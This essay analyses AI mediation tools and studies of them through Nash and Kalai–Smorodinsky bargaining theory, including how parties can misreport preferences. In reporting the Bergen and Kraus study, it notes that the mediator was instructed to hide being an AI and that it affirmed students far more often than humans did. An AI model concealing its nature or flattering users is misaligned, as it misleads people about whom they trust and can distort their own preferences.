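Whether this package is the Nash solution depends on what each partner would get if the talks failed. Suppose for simplicity that only the shares matter, each partner's utility is proportional to their share, and the bakery is worth 100. As in the earlier division of 10 units, every unit by which Maya's disagreement utility exceeds Daniel's adds half a unit to her Nash share, so she receives 60 only if a breakdown would leave her 20 units better off than Daniel. One reader made a similar point by asking whether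 the argument was that Maya could find a new baker more easily than Daniel could find a new manager. But if the original agreement stays in force when the talks fail, Daniel keeps his half and has no reason to accept 40 per cent unless the other terms make up for it.

Clarke's *Show HN* post does not mention a disagreement point, but in replies to readers he said that the system looks for agreements that both parties prefer to their BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). Neither the post nor those replies explain how the system determines what that alternative is worth to each party. The post also reports no tests, so readers can't tell how often people accept the drafts or how close the search comes to the largest Nash product. Clarke told one reader that divorcing couples had shown interest, but that he wanted to be sure the system worked on less serious problems first.

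A professional mediator objected in the same discussion that mediators help people find their own agreement and seldom propose one. The mediator recalled a $50,000 contract dispute that one side dropped as soon as it got an apology. Clarke answered that the parties still decide, and that the interviews are meant to bring out wishes the parties haven't stated. The dispute is a hard case for any program that searches through drafts, because until somebody thinks of an apology, no draft includes one and the best available compromise is some amount of money.

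### Power in the proposal

A reader called vintermann complained that the system didn't seem to account for power. If one side cares deeply about something, and the other is indifferent but can veto it, a Nash agreement won't be fair in the usual sense. Suppose a woman in a wheelchair wants to build a ramp across a shared path. The ramp is worth $10,000 to her, and her neighbour doesn't mind either way but must agree to it. If nothing happens without an agreement, and both value money in proportion to its amount, she pays the neighbour $5,000 for permission under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

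Other readers defended the rule. One argued that it accounts for differences in power that everyday fairness leaves out, and that everyday fairness protects people from robbers only because a state will punish them. Another, maxaw, asked why a party with more power would volunteer for a mediator that reduced its power. Rawls and his critics had the same dispute over threats, and maxaw's argument has the same weakness here. The neighbour would be better off with $100 than with no deal, so the need for consent can't explain a payment of $5,000.

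Vintermann proposed a negotiator with enough authority to bring the party happy with the status quo to the table and to reject exploitative proposals. A website lacks that authority, but it could show both sides the disagreement point behind each draft, so the woman would know the $5,000 was the price of a veto before she accepted it as fair.

### What a party can gain by misreporting

Another reader predicted that people would make extreme demands and pretend to care more than they do. Someone replied that Nash's invariance axiom prevents this, because calling everything a million times more important does not change the solution. That is correct if a party exaggerates everything equally, but parties can mislead a mediator in other ways.

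In the earlier pie example, party 2 increased its share under the Nash solution by hiding its risk aversion, reporting a utility of 1−x instead of √(1−x), where x is party 1's share. The same lie also increases party 2's share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

| Party 2's report | Nash share | True utility | Kalai–Smorodinsky share | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.333 | 0.577 | 0.382 | 0.618 |
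| Pretends that utility is linear | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.707 |

A party who tells this lie gains a sixth of the pie under Nash and slightly less than an eighth under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Crawford and Varian's 1979 result implies that no other report does better under the Nash solution, unless the party claims to love risk. If everyone tells this lie, the mediator proposes an equal split to every pair, and the interviews about the pie serve no purpose.

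Party 2 could go further and claim to love risk, with a utility of (1−x)². If the mediator can't use lotteries, the Nash solution gives party 2 two thirds of the pie. If it can use them, it proposes a coin toss for the whole pie, which is worth 0.5 to party 2, less than it would have got by being honest.

When there are several issues, parties can also lie about their priorities. Suppose a brother and sister inherit a house and a boat and can share the use of each in any proportion. The house is worth 8 to the sister and 2 to the brother, and the boat is worth 2 to her and 8 to him. If both are honest, the Nash solution gives her the house and him the boat, for a utility of 8 each. If she claims that the house is worth 4 to her and the boat 6, she gets the house and a sixth of the boat. Her true utility rises to 8.33, and his falls to 6.67. But if he also lies, claiming that the boat is worth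 4 to him and the house 6, the mediator gives her the boat and him the house, and each has a true utility of 2.

Private interviews make this kind of lie risky, because the sister has to guess what her brother will say. Clarke claims that his system leans towards rewarding honesty, but doesn't claim that this has been proved. He accepts that a party could get a better deal by overstating its BATNA, but argues that the other side might then reject a proposal when an honest report would have led to agreement.

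The risk is smaller than this suggests. Suppose two parties divide 10 units and would both get 0 without an agreement. If one falsely claims to have an alternative worth 4, the Nash solution gives it 7 instead of 5. The other still gets 3, which is better than nothing, so it has reason to accept. Lying prevents a deal only if the two claims add up to more than 10, as they would if each party claimed 6. Fear of that outcome may keep people from claiming too much, but they can still gain by lying.

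### Inferring preferences before mediation

People can also mislead a mediator unintentionally, by misjudging their own wishes or describing them badly. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested how well a language model can work out what somebody wants in the private conversation that ideally comes before a mediation. In a survey they cite, 34 per cent of mediators skipped this conversation in civil cases and 61 per cent in family cases.

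Their system uses four copies of GPT-4o with different instructions. One talks to the participant, one predicts the participant's priorities and state of mind, one approves or rejects each message before it goes out, and one writes a summary for a human mediator. The participants were students who imagined sharing a home with two other people and disagreeing with them about chores, quiet hours and guests. In the first study, 20 students prepared for the negotiation with the system and 18 with professional mediators, for eight to ten minutes each.

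The system's predictions had a root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error that weights large mistakes more heavily) of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators. This is promising for a mediator that needs utilities, but it may not be accurate enough. If the errors are on the 5-point scale from the students' surveys, two errors of 0.61 in opposite directions could reverse the order of issues that a student rated one point apart, and the example of the brother and sister shows the harm a reversed order can do.

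Students' trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts in the two groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 with the system and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a person. The prompt told the model not to mention that it was an AI unless a student asked, so these ratings may partly reflect what students assumed about who or what was mediating.

The interviews may also have changed the preferences they were meant to discover. The system affirmed what students said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, about twice the human rate of 18.9 per cent. Students who talked to the system then rated the issues 0.20 points more important on average, while those who talked to a person rated them 0.36 points less important. Bergen and Kraus interpret the rise as a sign that people were becoming entrenched.

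For a second study with 22 students, the researchers told the system to challenge vague answers and ask about backup plans. The rate of affirmation fell to 16.8 per cent. Students' confidence in their ability to negotiate rose significantly, which it had not done with the first version. Their trust in the mediator had risen significantly with the first version but did not with this one. A mediator that flatters people less may get better information from them but less goodwill, although these studies can't settle that because the groups were small and tested at different times.

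Neither study included an actual negotiation, and the system doesn't pursue a bargaining solution. Its instructions forbid it to suggest outcomes, and it has no information about what the other housemates want. But its questions about backup plans could help a later mediator estimate the disagreement point, and Bergen and Kraus plan to run the system for every party to a dispute at once.

### A buyer, a seller and two bad reviews

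In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people each play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer, played by GPT-4o, who believed he had received the wrong basketball jersey. The seller had refused a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Two GPT-5 models mediated 55 of the disputes, with the smaller model deciding when to step in and the larger one writing the message. An untrained person mediated each of another 50, and the remaining 59 had no mediator.

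Each seller divided 100 points among four aims, and the mediators could see both sides' points. Hale and Gratch scored walking away as 0 and measured success mainly by the sum of the two sides' points, a measure close to the utilitarian sum. The human mediators' bonus also depended on how much of the possible joint gain the parties achieved. Neither the AI nor the human mediators were told to look for a Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

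The choice of rule would have affected the outcome. The buyer assigned 57 points to a full refund, 16 to removing the seller's review, 14 to keeping his own review online and 13 to an apology. Sellers on average assigned 38.9 points to avoiding a refund, 30.3 to removing the buyer's review, 15.7 to keeping their own review and 15.1 to an apology. The table uses these figures and assumes that a partial refund gives each side half its refund points and that both sides apologise.

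| Agreement | Buyer | Seller | Sum | Product of gains over 0 | Product of gains over the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, both reviews removed | 86 | 45.4 | 131.4 | 3,904 | Seller refuses |
| Full refund, only the buyer's review removed | 70 | 61.1 | 131.1 | 4,277 | 364 |
| Partial refund, only the buyer's review removed | 41.5 | 80.6 | 122.1 | 3,343 | 714 |

The sum of the two scores is largest if both reviews are removed, because removing the seller's review raises the buyer's score by 0.3 points more than it lowers the seller's, which drops from 61.1 to 45.4. The Nash product is largest if the seller's review stays.

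In the story, though, if one side walks away, the seller keeps the money and both reviews stay online. That outcome is worth 54.6 points to the average seller and 14 to the buyer, not 0. With those values as the disagreement point, a partial refund gives the largest Nash product, and the agreement with the largest sum of points would leave the seller worse off than no agreement. Zero is the right value for the bonus, which sellers lost if the talks failed. Even so, 87 of the 164 disputes ended with one side walking away, so something besides points seems to have mattered.

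Parties walked away from 47 per cent of disputes with an AI mediator, 54 per cent without a mediator and 58 per cent with a human one, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The result for emotion was clearer. The share of negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator intervened to 0.18 afterwards, while there was no significant fall with human mediators. However, another language model scored the emotions, and its ratings agreed moderately with people's for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness.

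The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. Its advantage over them in joint points was larger when the two sides' priorities differed more, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The human mediators were also untrained, and they did no better at preventing walkouts than having no mediator. A comparison with professional mediators, in disputes between two people, would be a much stronger test.

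Hale and Gratch also asked the study's participants to state their priorities again after the dispute, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.58. This could be a problem for any mediator that works from stated preferences. If people's priorities change while they argue, or were never firm, the Nash solution calculated from an interview may no longer be the Nash solution by the time they read the draft.

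*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested AI mediators on simulated parties, using six training cases from Harvard Law School. A language model scored how far the parties agreed at each stage. In the hardest setting, agreement rose by 10.65 percentage points with a mediator designed to notice misunderstandings and hostility, and by 7.01 with a generic one. A higher score does not necessarily mean a fairer division, because agreement can also rise when the weaker side gives in.

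### Simulating the bargain

The people affected by a decision often cannot all meet to agree on it. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system should then estimate what they would have agreed to, and spend only as much effort on the estimate as the decision deserves. Co-author Zhi-Xuan had previously argued for negotiated norms as an alternative to maximising a sum.

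Suppose an AI system controls the doors of a block of flats and has a rule against admitting anyone without the resident's approval. A plumber arrives to stop a leak that is flooding the flat below, but the resident isn't answering the phone. The system can apply the rule, which takes almost no computation and keeps the plumber out. Or it can simulate a bargain by modelling what the resident and the downstairs neighbour want and what would happen without an agreement, then working out what they would settle on. Both would probably want the plumber let in, perhaps under supervision.

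Levine and colleagues suggest the Nash product as a measure of the ideal agreement, with gains measured from what people would get without cooperating. The system should choose the method with the highest expected value of

(product of the gains) − (cost of using the method),

where the cost includes computation and the effort of asking people for information. Simulation is worthwhile if what it reveals about people's utilities raises the expected product by more than the simulation costs.

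In one experiment, a language model could either apply rules or simulate a bargain. The two methods differed in accuracy and in how much computation they used, and a simple prompt encouraged the model to choose between them according to the case. This is evidence that developers can steer a model to use computation sensibly. Establishing that real stakeholders would reach the simulated agreement would require a different test, in which they bargain over the same cases.

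The formula subtracts a cost from the Nash product, which destroys the product's invariance to rescaling. Suppose the rule gives both people a gain of 4, for a product of 16, at no cost. Simulation gives both a gain of 5, for a product of 25, at a cost of 10. The rule then scores 16 and simulation scores 15. If we double the scale of the resident's utility, which doesn't change the resident's choices, the products become 32 and 50. The rule now scores 32 and simulation scores 40, so the formula switches to simulation. Taking the logarithm of the product before subtracting the cost would solve this, because doubling the scale would then add the same amount to both scores.

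The formula also treats uncertainty differently from the Nash solution. Suppose the system thinks an action will give one person a gain of 10 and the other nothing, with each equally likely to be the one who gains. Each has an expected gain of 5, so the Nash solution would score the action as 25. The formula scores it as 0, because the product of the two people's actual gains is 0 in either case. That makes sense if they already know who would gain, because the other person would have no reason to agree. But if they are as uncertain as the system is, both might welcome the gamble.

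A simulated bargain gives people less opportunity to lie in an interview, although they can still influence what a model infers about them through what they write elsewhere. It also removes a safeguard that Mediator.ai keeps, which is that Maya and Daniel can reject a draft if the system has misjudged what they want or what they could get without an agreement. The resident cannot reject the bargain beforehand, because they find out about it only after the plumber has been in the flat.
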